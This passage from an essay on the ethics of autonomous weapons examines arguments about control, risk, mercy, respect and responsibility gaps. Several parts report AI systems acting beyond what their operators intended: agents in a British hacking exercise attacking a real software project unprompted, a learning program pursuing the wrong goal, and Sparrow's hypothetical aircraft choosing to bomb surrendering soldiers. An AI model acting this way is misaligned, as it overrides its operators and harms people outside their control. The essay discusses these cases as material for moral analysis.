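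His exceptions cause a further problem. He thinks any ban must allow systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots at incoming missiles. This fits his principle that machines must not initiate the intentional killing of humans, since nobody is on board a missile. So does the exception he suggests for weapons that attack only unmanned submarines. But he also thinks people would probably welcome autonomous weapons that protect refugees, and that states would have to debate whether to allow them in combat zones without non-combatants. In these cases the machines might choose which people to kill. They would still lack empathy when no civilians were nearby, although their mistakes would be less dangerous to civilians.

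Nobody suggests allowing mass rape in areas without civilians, and Dige says it would be just as evil if all the victims were combatants. If the absence of civilians could make an autonomous weapon acceptable, the weapon is not evil in itself. Wallach may have made his exceptions for diplomatic reasons, since they are part of a ten-point plan for getting states to agree on a ban. But then his moral principle still commits him to condemning anyone who sends a robot to guard refugees and lets it decide to kill their attackers.

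### What "uncontrollable" can mean

Some weapons cannot be aimed at all. Suppose a general releases thousands of armed balloons and lets the wind carry them across an enemy country. He cannot know or influence where they will land, so if one hits a barracks, it is by luck. Both premises look right in this case, and they support an absolute ban on attacking a populated country this way.

Few AI weapons resemble the balloons. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, points out that a weapon programmed to hunt enemy tanks can attack only things in that category, so its user aims at a class of objects instead of an individual one. The user can also aim by choosing where to deploy it. Even the balloons would threaten no civilians over a stretch of ocean that held only enemy warships. Sparrow likewise denies that autonomous weapons are "inherently indiscriminate", because submarine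 warfare involves few civilian targets and tanks mostly look different from cars on radar.

A user can aim other weapons, but their effects spread. The general with the smallpox hits the barracks he wanted to hit but cannot control how the disease spreads from there. The effects of landmines spread over time, since many victims step on them after the war has ended. Whether this supports an absolute ban depends on whether anyone can contain the effects. Nobody can contain smallpox, but Dige mentions the clearly marked minefield between North and South Korea as a possible example of mines that are not inherently indiscriminate.

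A philosopher could still invent an exception to a ban on germ weapons, such as using them on an island with only enemy soldiers on it and no way off. Dige answers such cases with an argument he developed mainly about torture and rape. Before governments can use forbidden means in an emergency, they have to develop them, store them and train people to use them. A cornered man might have an excuse for throwing acid at his attacker, but that doesn't entitle anyone to carry acid around just in case. The same reasoning supports an absolute ban on germ weapons as a policy, even if one imaginary use would be harmless.

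Some AI weapons could belong in the same category as mines and biological weapons. Leveringhaus worries about an autonomous submarine that is still hunting on the high seas after the war is over, when nobody knows how to switch it off. This is a strong reason against building such a submarine without a dependable way of ending its mission, but a much weaker reason against building a munition that runs out of fuel after twenty minutes.

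The munition in the lorry case can be aimed, and its effects stay where it strikes, but like a rifle, it sometimes strikes the wrong thing. A marksman who misses one shot in twenty has still aimed all twenty, so the first premise is false if "cannot control" means "cannot control every time". A critic could insist that nobody really aims a weapon that might go astray, but then the second premise would forbid every rifle and artillery shell.

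A weapon can fail so often that its user can no longer claim to be aiming it. If the munition is as likely to hit lorries as armoured vehicles, a commander who sends it down a market road is attacking the traffic as a whole. But this argument depends on how often the munition fails and what else is on the road, so it cannot justify an absolute ban.

Now suppose nobody knows the failure rate. The commander wants to destroy armoured vehicles but has no good reason to think the munition will avoid hitting the lorries. If she launches it over a busy road, she acts wrongly even if it hits no lorries, just as a drunk driver acts wrongly even if he gets home without hitting anyone. I think much of the argument's appeal comes from cases like this.

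The commander has acted recklessly, but whether an act is reckless depends on the circumstances. The same launch might be innocent over an empty desert, or over the busy road after enough successful trials. Leveringhaus similarly thinks that deploying unpredictable autonomous weapons is reckless in many settings, especially the kinds of places where states have fought over the last twenty-five years, but perhaps not in extremely remote ones. He gives the examples of a tank that runs over a civilian on its way to a target and a submarine that mistakes a boat full of refugees for a warship.

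### Imposing risk without consent

A more general version of the argument leaves out aiming and holds that anyone who exposes other people to an uncontrolled risk without their consent wrongs them, even if no harm follows. This would cover driverless cars and AI agents as well as weapons. For example, if a man points a revolver with one of its six chambers loaded at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger, most people would say he wrongs the stranger even if the gun doesn't fire and the stranger never finds out.

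A strict rule against exposing people to risk without their consent would forbid too much. A woman who drives to the shops exposes every pedestrian on the way to a tiny risk of death without asking them. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis, because people who could never impose a risk on anyone could hardly do anything. The rule would also forbid building bridges. Simpson and Müller describe a bridge that collapses after rainfall so heavy that engineers expect it only once in 300 years. They think nobody is to blame for the deaths, because making the bridge strong enough would have used resources better spent elsewhere.

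No driver can rule out a burst tyre or a child running into the road, so the rule would forbid all driving if a risk counted as uncontrolled whenever any chance of harm remained. Defenders of the rule might reply that drivers and engineers control the risks they impose, but that is true only if "uncontrolled" means that the chance of harm is high or unknown. The rule then no longer forbids every AI system that can fail, and someone has to find out how each one performs.

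They might also say that pedestrians consent to traffic because they benefit from it. But infants don't consent to anything, and the idea of consent is very strained in war. Brian Williams claims that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes on militants to the Pakistani army's more destructive operations. Sparrow answers that choosing between two threats to one's life is not meaningful consent to either. Any justification for exposing these people to the risk must therefore rest on something other than their consent.

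Dige notes that much depends on how one phrases the question. Hardly any parents would agree to let a drunk lorry driver kill their children in return for the convenience of having a car, but they accept some risk of this, which they hope to reduce by driving carefully.

The man with the revolver imposes an enormous risk for no good reason. If the chance of death were one in a hundred million and he were driving a patient to hospital, few people would object. So whether it is wrong to impose a risk depends on how large the risk is, what it is for, and whether people share it fairly. One could say, in Thomson's terms, that drivers infringe a right of pedestrians without violating it. On that view, anyone who imposes a risk owes the people exposed to it a justification, even if nothing goes wrong. The problem of paralysis shows that such justifications must often exist, but not that the commander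 has one to offer the lorry driver. A perfectly reliable machine would impose no risk of this kind, so this objection too depends entirely on lack of control.

### The option not to kill

Another of Leveringhaus's arguments concerns killing when no human is present. Soldiers have often held their fire even under orders to attack. A sniper with a young sentry in her sights may watch him unwrap his lunch and decide not to shoot. Once an autonomous weapon has selected him as a target, it carries out its program, and nobody can reconsider.

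Enemy soldiers have no right to be spared, but Leveringhaus argues that pity and mercy can be good reasons not to kill someone even when killing them is permitted, especially as many soldiers die only because they were in the wrong place at the wrong time. He admits that modern weapons separated soldiers from their victims before autonomous ones did. During the war in Kosovo, NATO pilots flew at 15,000 feet and never saw their targets, though they still had to decide whether to push the button.

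Leveringhaus acknowledges that the argument cannot support an absolute ban. If nobody owes the sentry mercy, other benefits can outweigh the loss of a chance to show it, and a large enough reduction in deaths might do so. He claims only that the benefits must be high, and he puts the burden of proof on those who defend the weapons. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* puts it on those who want a ban, except on the question of whether the weapons can comply with the laws of war. Soldiers can also use their freedom to do worse than their orders, for example by taking revenge on prisoners, which a machine that cannot show mercy also cannot do. Leveringhaus gives no figures for how often soldiers show mercy or do worse than their orders.

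Perfect reliability would not meet his objection, since a machine that always follows its program never spares anyone out of pity. But the ability to stop an attack, which is one part of control, does matter to his objection, because an operator who watches each attack and has time to call it off can spare the sentry. Knowing exactly what the weapon will do, or how rarely it fails, would not let her do that.

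### Respect for the enemy

Sparrow's argument concerns what people owe their enemies even while trying to kill them. He takes it from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that whatever one intentionally does to a person must be aimed at him as a subject, so that he could recognise it as directed at him. An attack that meets this condition is still a relation between people. A soldier who considers whether a man is a combatant before shooting acknowledges that the man might have had a right not to be attacked. When an autonomous weapon selects and kills the man, it can seem that nobody decided he should die, and so that this relation is missing.

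Sparrow himself points out that this argument treats the robot as the killer. A robot that isn't a moral agent may be better understood as a tool of the officer who launches it. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away rarely knows whom he will kill, and a mine kills whoever happens to set it off. If a relation of respect is possible in those cases, it is hard to see why it would be impossible with an autonomous weapon. Sparrow adds that the comparison may instead make some people more uneasy about mines. He also notes that the more enthusiasts praise a weapon's ability to make complex decisions, the harder it is to see it as merely a tool.

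Sparrow then argues instead from what the officer expresses by choosing such a weapon. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes him no suffering, but it is wrong because it shows contempt for his humanity. Convention partly determines what counts as mutilation, but the duty to respect the dead is more fundamental. Sparrow thinks sending a robot to kill people similarly treats them like vermin, and cites a survey that found strong public hostility to the idea.

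He considers the case against autonomous weapons weaker than critics might like because it relies on shared attitudes. He also finds it unsettling to use an agreement to add a weapon to a category that is supposed to exist independently of agreements, but he points out that many people once considered chemical weapons legitimate.

Relying on convention is a problem because conventions change. Quillette's *In Defence of Combat Robots* (2018) reports polling by Michael Horowitz, published in 2016, in which Americans became much more willing to use autonomous weapons if this would protect US forces. They were also more willing to support developing such weapons if they feared that other countries or armed groups would do so. Simpson and Müller observe that people find it easier to forgo a future gain than to give up a benefit they already have, which suggests that opposition could weaken once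 armies own these weapons.

None of this refutes Sparrow directly. People might support a weapon that protects their own soldiers and still think that it treats the enemy like vermin. But if people stopped thinking so, then on Sparrow's account, launching the same weapon at the same soldiers would no longer be disrespectful. A convention can be a good reason for a ban while it lasts, but it is a poor basis for calling a weapon evil in itself, because something evil in itself, such as mass rape, would not become acceptable just because a society had got used to it.

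Sparrow's argument about what using such a weapon expresses does not depend on a lack of control. In his view, using a machine that killed only the right soldiers would show them the same contempt. He developed the argument partly because he thought machines might distinguish targets better than people in some settings, and he wanted to know what could still be wrong with using them.

Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, tries to refute the respect argument by imagining a war that only robots fight. Nations agree to send their machines into a zone without civilians and to accept the outcome. Madock sets aside worries about unjust causes and tyrannical winners, and reasons that a war without deaths must be permissible. Yet he takes the respect argument to forbid autonomous weapons because they cannot respect their fellow combatants. He concludes that the argument would forbid a permissible war,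 and so rejects it.

But Sparrow objects to how robots treat the people they kill, and in this war they destroy only other robots, which insults no one. Leveringhaus has no reason to object either, since there is no human to spare. Madock's example therefore counts only against the view that autonomous weapons are wrong whatever they attack. He doesn't recommend deploying them, and he allows that his argument could be read as showing that a human must always be behind a decision to kill.

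Sparrow's argument would be harder to defend if human soldiers returned to the zone and the robots killed only combatants, and fewer of them than a human army would. The soldiers might well prefer to face the robots. Sparrow could still say that using robots against them is an insult, but he would have to explain why avoiding the insult is worth the additional deaths.

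## The argument that no one can answer for what the system does

When soldiers unlawfully kill civilians, a court can try to find out who gave the order and who fired. If an autonomous weapon kills them, there may be nobody the court could fairly convict. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the underlying problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). According to The Irish Times (2023), the philosopher John Danaher calls the paper "an obscure article in an obscure journal", but researchers now debate its idea widely.

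People normally hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible for what it does, because they control it. If a well-maintained car's brakes fail, we blame the manufacturer instead of the driver, since the driver could do nothing about it. But a machine that learns while in use can change the rules it acts on, and then neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. Matthias infers that neither has enough control to be fairly held responsible. He thinks society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

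This inference does not always hold. A man who lets an untrained guard dog loose in a playground can't predict which child it will bite, but he is still to blame for the bite, because he knew that something like it might happen and could have kept the dog on a lead. Unpredictable behaviour leaves no one responsible only if the people who released the machine could not reasonably have foreseen even the kind of harm it did, or if they were entitled to take the risk.

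### Sparrow's argument

Some philosophers think the gap makes autonomous weapons wrong in principle. Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, points out that this is a stronger claim than worrying about their spread or their abuse by states. The best-known version comes from Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*. He imagines a robot aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. He stipulates that the bombing is not a targeting error and that the machine has reasons for it, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources or that the deaths would frighten other enemy soldiers. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

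The designers are to blame if they were careless. But if they warned the army that the aircraft sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the army takes on the risk. A machine that learns from experience may also act in ways its designers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them for this to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commander who launched the aircraft looks like a better candidate for responsibility. An officer who fires artillery accepts that some shells will land off target, and she answers for the people they kill. Sparrow accepts this comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable. He thinks it fails if the machine really chooses its own targets, because the commander would then be punished for a choice she neither made nor controlled.

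The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that destroying it or restricting its freedom would be punishment only if it could suffer, and in a way that would make people feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. Such a machine would be a moral person, so sending it into battle would be no better than sending a human soldier, and armies would lose their main reason for building it.

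Requiring a person to approve every attack would avoid the problem for a while, but Sparrow doubts that armies would keep the requirement. Air combat may become too fast for human decisions, and enemies can jam the radio link. Human approval may also fail to settle who is responsible. If a pilot relies on a computer display to tell friend from foe and the display is wrong, it is unclear how much he is to blame for the deaths.

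Sparrow's conclusion that armies may not use such weapons also requires the premise that a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He bases this partly on respect for the enemy. He also says that relatives are entitled to know who is responsible for a death and the reasons for it, and that nobody could prosecute war crimes without identifying the people responsible. He accepts that no one is responsible for some accidents, so a weapon fails his test only if it is "typically impossible" to hold anyone responsible for the casualties it causes. An army could still make the commander take the blame, but that would be unfair, so using the weapon wrongs either its victims or the commander.

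The argument concerns autonomy more than unreliability. Sparrow remarks that sending a child assassin might be a more reliable way to kill a particular enemy than dropping a bomb from a great height. An inaccurate weapon that makes no real choices leaves no gap in responsibility. Sparrow wrote in 2007 that existing autonomous weapons were still like other long-range weapons that may go astray. On his account, the commander whose munition hit the lorry is in the same position as the artillery officer.

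The AI agents that attacked a real software project in the British hacking exercise are closer to his imagined aircraft, because nobody had told them to. But people chose the test conditions, so it is far from obvious that nobody could answer for what happened.

### Child soldiers and learner drivers

Sparrow thinks machines may long remain like child soldiers, who make decisions that their commanders don't fully control but are too young to be fully responsible for them. Simpson and Müller accept that such gaps in responsibility exist. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys abducted and killed a British toddler, James Bulger. If the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen the killing, nobody was fully responsible for it.

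Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in and around northern Uganda, armed them and led them into attacks. Simpson and Müller say Kony and his adult lieutenants are undoubtedly responsible for the resulting murders, even though the children could, to some extent, decide for themselves.

Kony may be an easy case because he wanted the murders to happen, so Simpson and Müller add an example with an innocent purpose. People have to learn to drive, but someone who lets a learner drive alone is negligent and is responsible if she runs someone over. The fact that she could almost drive doesn't excuse him. By the same reasoning, officers and politicians who send out a machine that isn't competent to choose targets are responsible for the people it wrongly kills.

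The parents in the Bulger case had not given their sons a dangerous task, but an army that launches an armed machine always gives it one. The reply is therefore very effective when people should have known that the machine was not up to its task. If nobody had tested how the aircraft responded to surrendering soldiers, the people who sent it to bomb soldiers are to blame for the massacre, however sophisticated the aircraft's reasons for attacking were.

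Simpson and Müller also suggest that a machine is in the child's position only if it can choose its own ends, and not if its programmers have fixed them. Some learning systems fit neither description. The video-game program mentioned earlier learned to run right instead of fetching the coin. Its designers did not manage to fix its goal, but it would be strange to say the program chose one.

### When the evidence was good

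The reply is weaker when the people who used the machine had good reason to trust it. Suppose an army tests the aircraft in 30,000 realistic trials with surrendering soldiers, including some in which clever opponents try to fool it, and it never attacks the soldiers. An officer then launches it in conditions the trials covered, and it bombs the column. Neither she nor the engineers were negligent.

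Simpson and Müller say that passing a driving test shows that a learner driver is competent enough to be responsible for her own driving, so if she later crashes through carelessness, she is to blame, not her instructor. A machine that passes its test doesn't become responsible for anything, so the evidence that clears the officer leaves nobody to blame. If a human soldier with a spotless record had murdered the prisoners, his commander might also be blameless, but a court could convict the soldier.

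Simpson and Müller can answer that someone can be responsible without being to blame. A company may be justified in selling a valuable drug with a rare side effect and still owe compensation to the patients the drug harms. The officer and her government could owe the dead soldiers' families an explanation and money, although nobody deserved punishment. They would then be responsible in one sense, but not in Sparrow's sense, which ties moral responsibility to praise and blame, punishment and reward.

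Whether the remaining gap rules out the weapon depends on what "typically" means in his test. Suppose a well-tested aircraft kills a thousand enemy fighters and wrongly kills one prisoner. The officer can answer for nearly all the deaths, since she launched the aircraft to kill those fighters. But if only wrongful deaths count, the aircraft would fail the test, because the army was careful and so nobody is to blame for the prisoner's death. A badly tested aircraft that killed fifty prisoners would pass, since the officers who neglected the testing would be to blame for every death. So the test is hard to defend if it counts only wrongful deaths.

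Few commanders will have evidence this good. A short driving test is informative because examiners already know a great deal about people. An examiner who sees a learner stop for one pedestrian can assume that the learner will also stop for one wearing a hat. Engineers can't assume as much about a neural network, so they need far more trials. Simpson and Müller's reply applies in full to a commander who launches despite poor evidence.

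### Taking responsibility in advance

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard think it is fair to blame a person for an outcome only if she intended it, caused it and understood what it would involve, and nobody meets all three conditions when a weapon behaves unpredictably. They propose to close the gap by holding people responsible if they knowingly and willingly accepted responsibility for such behaviour beforehand, as Chomanski explains in *A Moral Bind?* (2023). Taddeo and Blanchard call this a "moral gambit" because the person hopes that nothing will go wrong but agrees to take the blame if it does.

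Suppose an officer wants to use an autonomous drone that disables vehicle engines near a checkpoint. The army may not order her to accept responsibility for the drone or assume that she accepts it because of her rank. It must tell her how the drone works and how predictable it is, and must have procedures for auditing its use and correcting mistakes. If she agrees and the drone disables a hospital's generator, she has to answer for the damage, even though she neither intended nor foresaw it.

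Taddeo and Blanchard allow this only for non-lethal weapons, meaning those not intended to kill or permanently injure people. With a lethal weapon, the officer would be gambling with other people's lives. Civilians have a right not to be attacked, and her willingness to take the blame doesn't remove it. Enemy soldiers are a harder case, since many people think they have given up that right. Taddeo and Blanchard answer that soldiers give it up only on the understanding that the enemy will kill them intentionally and when military necessity requires it, which doesn't cover being killed because someone's gamble failed.

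The line between lethal and non-lethal weapons is less sharp than this suggests, because it depends on a weapon's purpose rather than its effects. A driver whose engine stops on a fast road may die, so the officer at the checkpoint is also gambling with lives. Taddeo and Blanchard want armies to reduce that risk as far as possible, but a lethal weapon used in an empty desert might still endanger fewer civilians than the drone does. Artillery crews also gamble with lives whenever they fire near people they don't mean to hit.

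The gambit itself also has a problem, because accepting blame doesn't make a person guilty. If a woman promises to take the blame for whatever her brother does tonight and he robs a bank, she isn't guilty of the robbery. Unlike her, the officer launched the weapon. But if the launch was reckless, the officer is to blame whether or not she accepted responsibility, and if it was reasonable, accepting responsibility doesn't make it less reasonable. She can still take on a duty to explain what happened, apologise, and perhaps resign, so that the victims' families at least have someone to face. A government minister may likewise resign over a mistake by staff he has never met.

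Chomanski doubts that armies would enforce even this much. On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon admitted that the strike was a mistake and punished nobody. In the US system, commanders decide whether to refer such cases for trial, and they have little reason to do so when a trial may call their own judgment into question. The example also weakens the claim that autonomy deprives victims of justice, since people carried out this strike and their superiors knew who they were.

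If armies did enforce the gambit, Chomanski fears the opposite problem, that an officer might refuse to use a weapon that would have saved lives, because people usually get blamed for the harm they do and not for the harm they fail to prevent. In the early 1980s, Henry Miller's team at the US Food and Drug Administration was ready to recommend a new kind of insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor found the evidence compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

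Chomanski concedes that armies may be less cautious than drug regulators. But he cites two lawyers who found that UN peacekeepers hardly ever used force to protect civilians, even after the UN had permitted it in response to the 1995 Srebrenica massacre. One reason the lawyers gave was that peacekeepers were more afraid of being penalized for acting than for doing nothing.

### Tracking and tracing

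Another approach is to design systems so that responsibility gaps don't arise. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to define "meaningful human control" precisely, which diplomats have not done. They borrow the idea from some philosophers of free will that a person controls an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons, and turn it into two conditions.

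The tracking condition requires a system to be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The tracing condition requires that the system's actions always be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or operating it.

In the lorry case, the commander's reasons were to destroy armoured vehicles and to spare civilians. The relevant facts were that the lorry was carrying pipes and had a civilian driver. The munition responded instead to the lorry's shape. Shape is usually a good guide to whether a vehicle is military, but it wasn't here. One mistake doesn't prove that the munition can't track the commander's reasons. But if it dives at every lorry with a high load, it fails the tracking condition on any road that such lorries use.

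Tracing depends on what people knew. If the commander had read about the lorries in a trial report and launched the munition anyway, investigators can trace the driver's death to her. If the engineers knew about the problem but left it out of the manual, investigators can trace the death to them. But suppose twenty engineers each saw a few odd results and nobody was in a position to put them together. They all helped cause the death, but none understood the danger well enough to answer for it. Blaming the operator instead would be unfair if she had no time to press the abort button.

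A munition could meet one condition without the other. It might hit only armoured vehicles although nobody understood how it worked, or hit lorries for reasons one engineer understood. Neither condition requires a radio link, so a munition that nobody can recall might still count as under meaningful human control, though it would not meet the ICRC's requirements.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out conditions for designers to aim for, but this doesn't show that every weapon can meet them. In the case of the well-tested aircraft, tracing leads to an officer who did nothing wrong, so it can identify someone to explain a death even when there is nobody to punish.

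### Directives written beforehand

Some systems, such as automatic defences against a cyberattack, act too fast for a person to follow. Others, such as underwater drones on long patrols, do so little for so long that nobody could keep paying attention. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, suggests that commanders should make their decisions about such systems beforehand and record them in an "advance control directive". She takes the idea from medicine, where people write down which treatments they would want if they became unable to decide for themselves.

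A commander would prepare a directive by working through possible situations in a simulator with lawyers and technical experts. They would slow down fast operations and speed up slow ones so that people could judge each decision. The directive would set out which missions the system may carry out, in what conditions and with how much risk, who answers for which of its functions, and what records it must keep. A directive for the munition might allow daytime attacks on one stretch of road except when civilian lorries were using it. After a wrongful death, investigators could check whether the commander had broken the directive or the munition had failed to follow it.

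Devitt acknowledges the weaknesses of the medical model. A good deal of evidence shows that advance care directives don't improve the outcomes that matter, partly because patients' conditions change quickly and doctors face choices nobody planned for. Military plans also go wrong. She cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed plan nearly led the British to disaster.

She answers that people can restrict a machine to functions for which planning works, and that a machine won't change its mind about the agreement. This is reasonable for a torpedo with a fixed program and a narrow task. It is less reassuring for the learning machines that worried Matthias, because their behaviour can change after the commander signs. A commander's directive also exposes strangers to risk, whereas patients accept risks to themselves.

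A directive can't cover behaviour that nobody imagined, but preparing one forces the commander to find out what the system is likely to do, and it leaves a record of what she knew. Devitt argues that the commander is responsible only if she had the relevant information and was free to refuse. Otherwise the army has merely arranged for her to take the blame. Devitt claims only that if the use of an autonomous weapon is justified, the weapon should have a directive.

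### If the machine would save lives

Suppose none of these measures fully closes the gap, and an army has to clear a town. It has good evidence that human soldiers would wrongly kill about twenty civilians, mostly through carelessness for which a court could convict someone. Well-tested machines would wrongly kill two, and nobody would be to blame.

A defender of Sparrow could compare the machines to a police force whose officers wear masks and no badge numbers. Even if these officers shot fewer innocent people than ordinary officers do, residents would have good reason to object, because they could never find out who had shot a relative or why, and officers would have little to fear if the shootings became more frequent. On this view, accountability is more than one benefit to weigh against others, because without it people can only hope that the number of deaths stays low.

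But the masks hide someone who is guilty, and nobody would be guilty of the deaths in the town. If the army sent soldiers instead, eighteen more civilians would die so that their families could have someone to blame. Before the operation, when nobody knows who will be killed, every civilian in the town has reason to prefer the machines. Simpson and Müller think the crucial moral question is whether the risk is fair, not whether someone is responsible for every death. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also argues that a responsibility gap is not necessarily a problem. The government could still investigate the two deaths, explain them to the families, pay compensation and withdraw the machines if they proved worse than expected.

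This second answer is more convincing when the machines would clearly save many lives, because having no one to blame is not a good enough reason to let eighteen people die. Still, the comparison with the police shows that somebody must have the power to stop using the machines and a strong reason to do so if deaths increase. Having no one to blame matters more when nobody knows whether the machines would kill fewer people, because officials who expect no blame have less reason to find out.

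## The argument that some failures are tolerable

The best-known argument for autonomous weapons is consequentialist, meaning that it judges an act only by its results. Suppose soldiers sent into a town would wrongly kill twenty civilians, while machines would wrongly kill two. The obvious defence of sending the machines is that fewer innocent people would die.

### Counting the dead

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Arkin gives six reasons to expect that robots will one day behave better than soldiers. A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire and risk destruction when it cannot tell whether someone is a fighter. Engineers can design it to have no anger or fear. It can also avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. This may have contributed to the American warship USS Vincennes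 shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Arkin also expects robots to have better sensors, to combine information faster, and to report crimes by the soldiers beside them.

He sets this against a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated non-combatants by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging their property. Seventeen per cent thought troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent non-combatant.

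These figures are alarming, but they don't show how often soldiers wrongly kill civilians, which we need to know to compare soldiers with machines. Robots that never get angry could still wrongly kill more civilians than soldiers do. If soldiers would wrongly kill 90 civilians in a campaign, 30 out of anger and 60 by mistake, robots that never got angry but killed twice as many by mistake would kill 120. Arkin himself lists telling combatants from non-combatants among the "daunting problems" that remain. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he suggests that there may be a moral imperative to use robots if they come to protect civilians better than soldiers do. But he expects this "not soon and not easily", and he supports a moratorium until the weapons meet international standards.

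Müller (2016), in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, thinks robots would make each war less terrible, partly because they don't rape and don't intentionally commit war crimes unless someone programs them to. He admits that they could make wars more likely in the short run, since a government that risks fewer of its own soldiers can go to war more easily. If robots made each war 30 per cent less deadly, more people would die overall if the number of wars rose by more than about 43 per cent.

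Müller doubts that the increase would be large, because remotely piloted drones already keep their operators out of danger. But this also weakens the case for robots. A drone operator thousands of miles away doesn't need to shoot first to protect herself, so robots have less of an advantage over her than over infantry.

Even if using these systems clearly saved lives, that would not satisfy someone who thinks rights limit what good results can justify. If a sheriff may not frame an innocent man to calm a riot and save lives, then a lower death toll isn't enough to make an act permissible.

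Unlike the sheriff, the army in the town doesn't want to harm anyone innocent, so a defender of rights can accept the machines. But she will want to know what the army could say to the two people the machines kill, especially if those two lived in a district that soldiers would never have entered. The army could answer that other people are alive as a result, but so could the sheriff. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise simple utilitarian arguments for AI because they obscure individual rights and ignore how fairly people share the risks.

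### How strong a bridge has to be

Simpson and Müller try to show, without relying on the total, that some failures are tolerable. They start with the example of a bridge. Engineers could nearly always make a bridge stronger, so someone has to decide what is strong enough. The answer depends on what the bridge costs to design and build, how valuable it is, how much harm to expect if it fails, and who would suffer that harm.

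To see why the last of these matters, suppose a mining company wants to carry ore on a bridge over a school playground. This bridge might have the same cost, value and expected number of deaths as one that the town's own drivers use. But the company would keep the profits while the children bore the risk, so the company ought to build a stronger one.

Engineers usually state the required reliability, or tolerance level, as a list of conditions that a bridge must withstand. In Simpson and Müller's example, the bridge must last 100 years at temperatures between −20 and +50 °C, survive earthquakes of up to 5.0 on the Richter scale, and carry vehicles of up to 5 tons.

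If the bridge collapses under those conditions, someone is responsible. An engineer who put too much sand in the concrete is to blame, and the official who approved the work probably is too. If the engineer met a legal standard that was too lax, and could not reasonably have known this, the public is responsible. If a driver causes the collapse by ignoring the weight limit, only the driver is to blame.

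If the bridge collapses in a flood more severe than it was required to withstand, Simpson and Müller think that perhaps nobody is responsible, just as nobody is usually responsible when lightning kills someone. But people decided how strong to make the bridge, which makes its collapse unlike a lightning strike. A bridge meant to last 100 years also has about a 28 per cent chance of meeting a once-in-300-years flood, if the chance is the same every year. The builders may be right to accept that risk if stronger piers would cost too much. But closing the road when the river rises costs very little, and officials who neglected to do so would be to blame for the deaths.

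### Failures that show only in large numbers

Nobody can specify a breaking point for a drug the way they can specify a weight limit. Suppose 20,000 people take mefloquine, and no more than 1 in 1,000 of them should hallucinate. That allows twenty hallucinations. If sixty people hallucinated, the company would be to blame for selling a drug that was too dangerous, even though nobody could prove which forty patients a better drug would have spared. A single case can still reveal another kind of carelessness, such as a doctor ignoring a warning in the patient's records.

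Regulators license drugs by type, while inspectors examine large bridges one by one. Autonomous weapons are more like drugs in this respect, because an army may buy thousands of copies of the same munition.

### Strict and non-strict levels

A tolerance level is strict if it allows no failures at all, usually because a failure would be too terrible. Any system can fail, so anyone who runs a system under a strict level is gambling. Someone will be to blame for every failure unless there is an excuse, and if that risk is too great, the owners should give up the project. The autonomous nuclear launch systems that Wallach wants to prohibit are a plausible example. A non-strict level allows some failures, though perhaps very few.

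The law can be stricter than morality. If a law makes a tiger's keeper pay for every injury it causes, he has to pay even when an earthquake breaks open the best cage anyone could have built, though he has done nothing wrong. Simpson and Müller note in passing that a strict legal limit on weapon failures might greatly reduce unjust deaths, even if some failures are morally tolerable. A government that had to pay for every civilian its robots wrongly killed would have a reason to improve the robots, and the victims' families would not have to prove carelessness.

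### One non-combatant for every 100 combatants

For weapons, the tolerance level has to specify how reliably they must attack only combatants. On Simpson and Müller's account, public authorities must regulate the weapons' design and manufacture, engineers must build them to the required level, and commanders must use them only within the stated limits. People who neglect these duties are to blame for the deaths that result. But if the level is not strict, it could be permissible to use robots that attack, say, one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. If everyone had done their part, nobody would be to blame for the attack on the non-combatant.

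They offer this ratio only as an illustration. It would make a poor standard, because it doesn't show how much danger any particular civilian is in. Robots that attacked 10,000 combatants at this rate would also attack 100 non-combatants. Each civilian's risk of attack would be 1 in 10,000 in a city of a million civilians, but 1 in 2 in a village of 200.

Simpson and Müller say that such an attack could infringe the victim's right without violating it, as turning the runaway trolley does. But turning the trolley kills one worker and saves five, so the bystander can justify the act even though she knows whom it will kill. A munition that dives at a lorry full of pipes saves nobody, and the commander would not have launched it if she had known what it would hit. She can justify only the launch, given what she knew at the time.

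Taking every care may be enough to avoid violating someone's rights, even if harm results. An ambulance driver who takes every care and still hits a child has arguably not violated the child's right, though hitting the child did no good. But if a commander defends her use of an AI weapon in this way, her defence is only as good as her information about the weapon.

Simpson and Müller call the result a "permissible malfunction blameworthiness gap". Unlike the gap in Sparrow's argument, it doesn't require a machine that chooses its own ends, and could arise even with an automatic lift. Müller adds that a technology would be unacceptable if it often caused deaths for which no one is responsible. He expects autonomous weapons to make such deaths rarer, because the weapons can record their instructions and actions, while investigators of ordinary battles often lack reliable evidence. Investigators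 could learn from such records that a commander broke the limits on a weapon's use, though they might not learn why a neural network mistook a lorry for a tank.

### What people owe when no one is to blame

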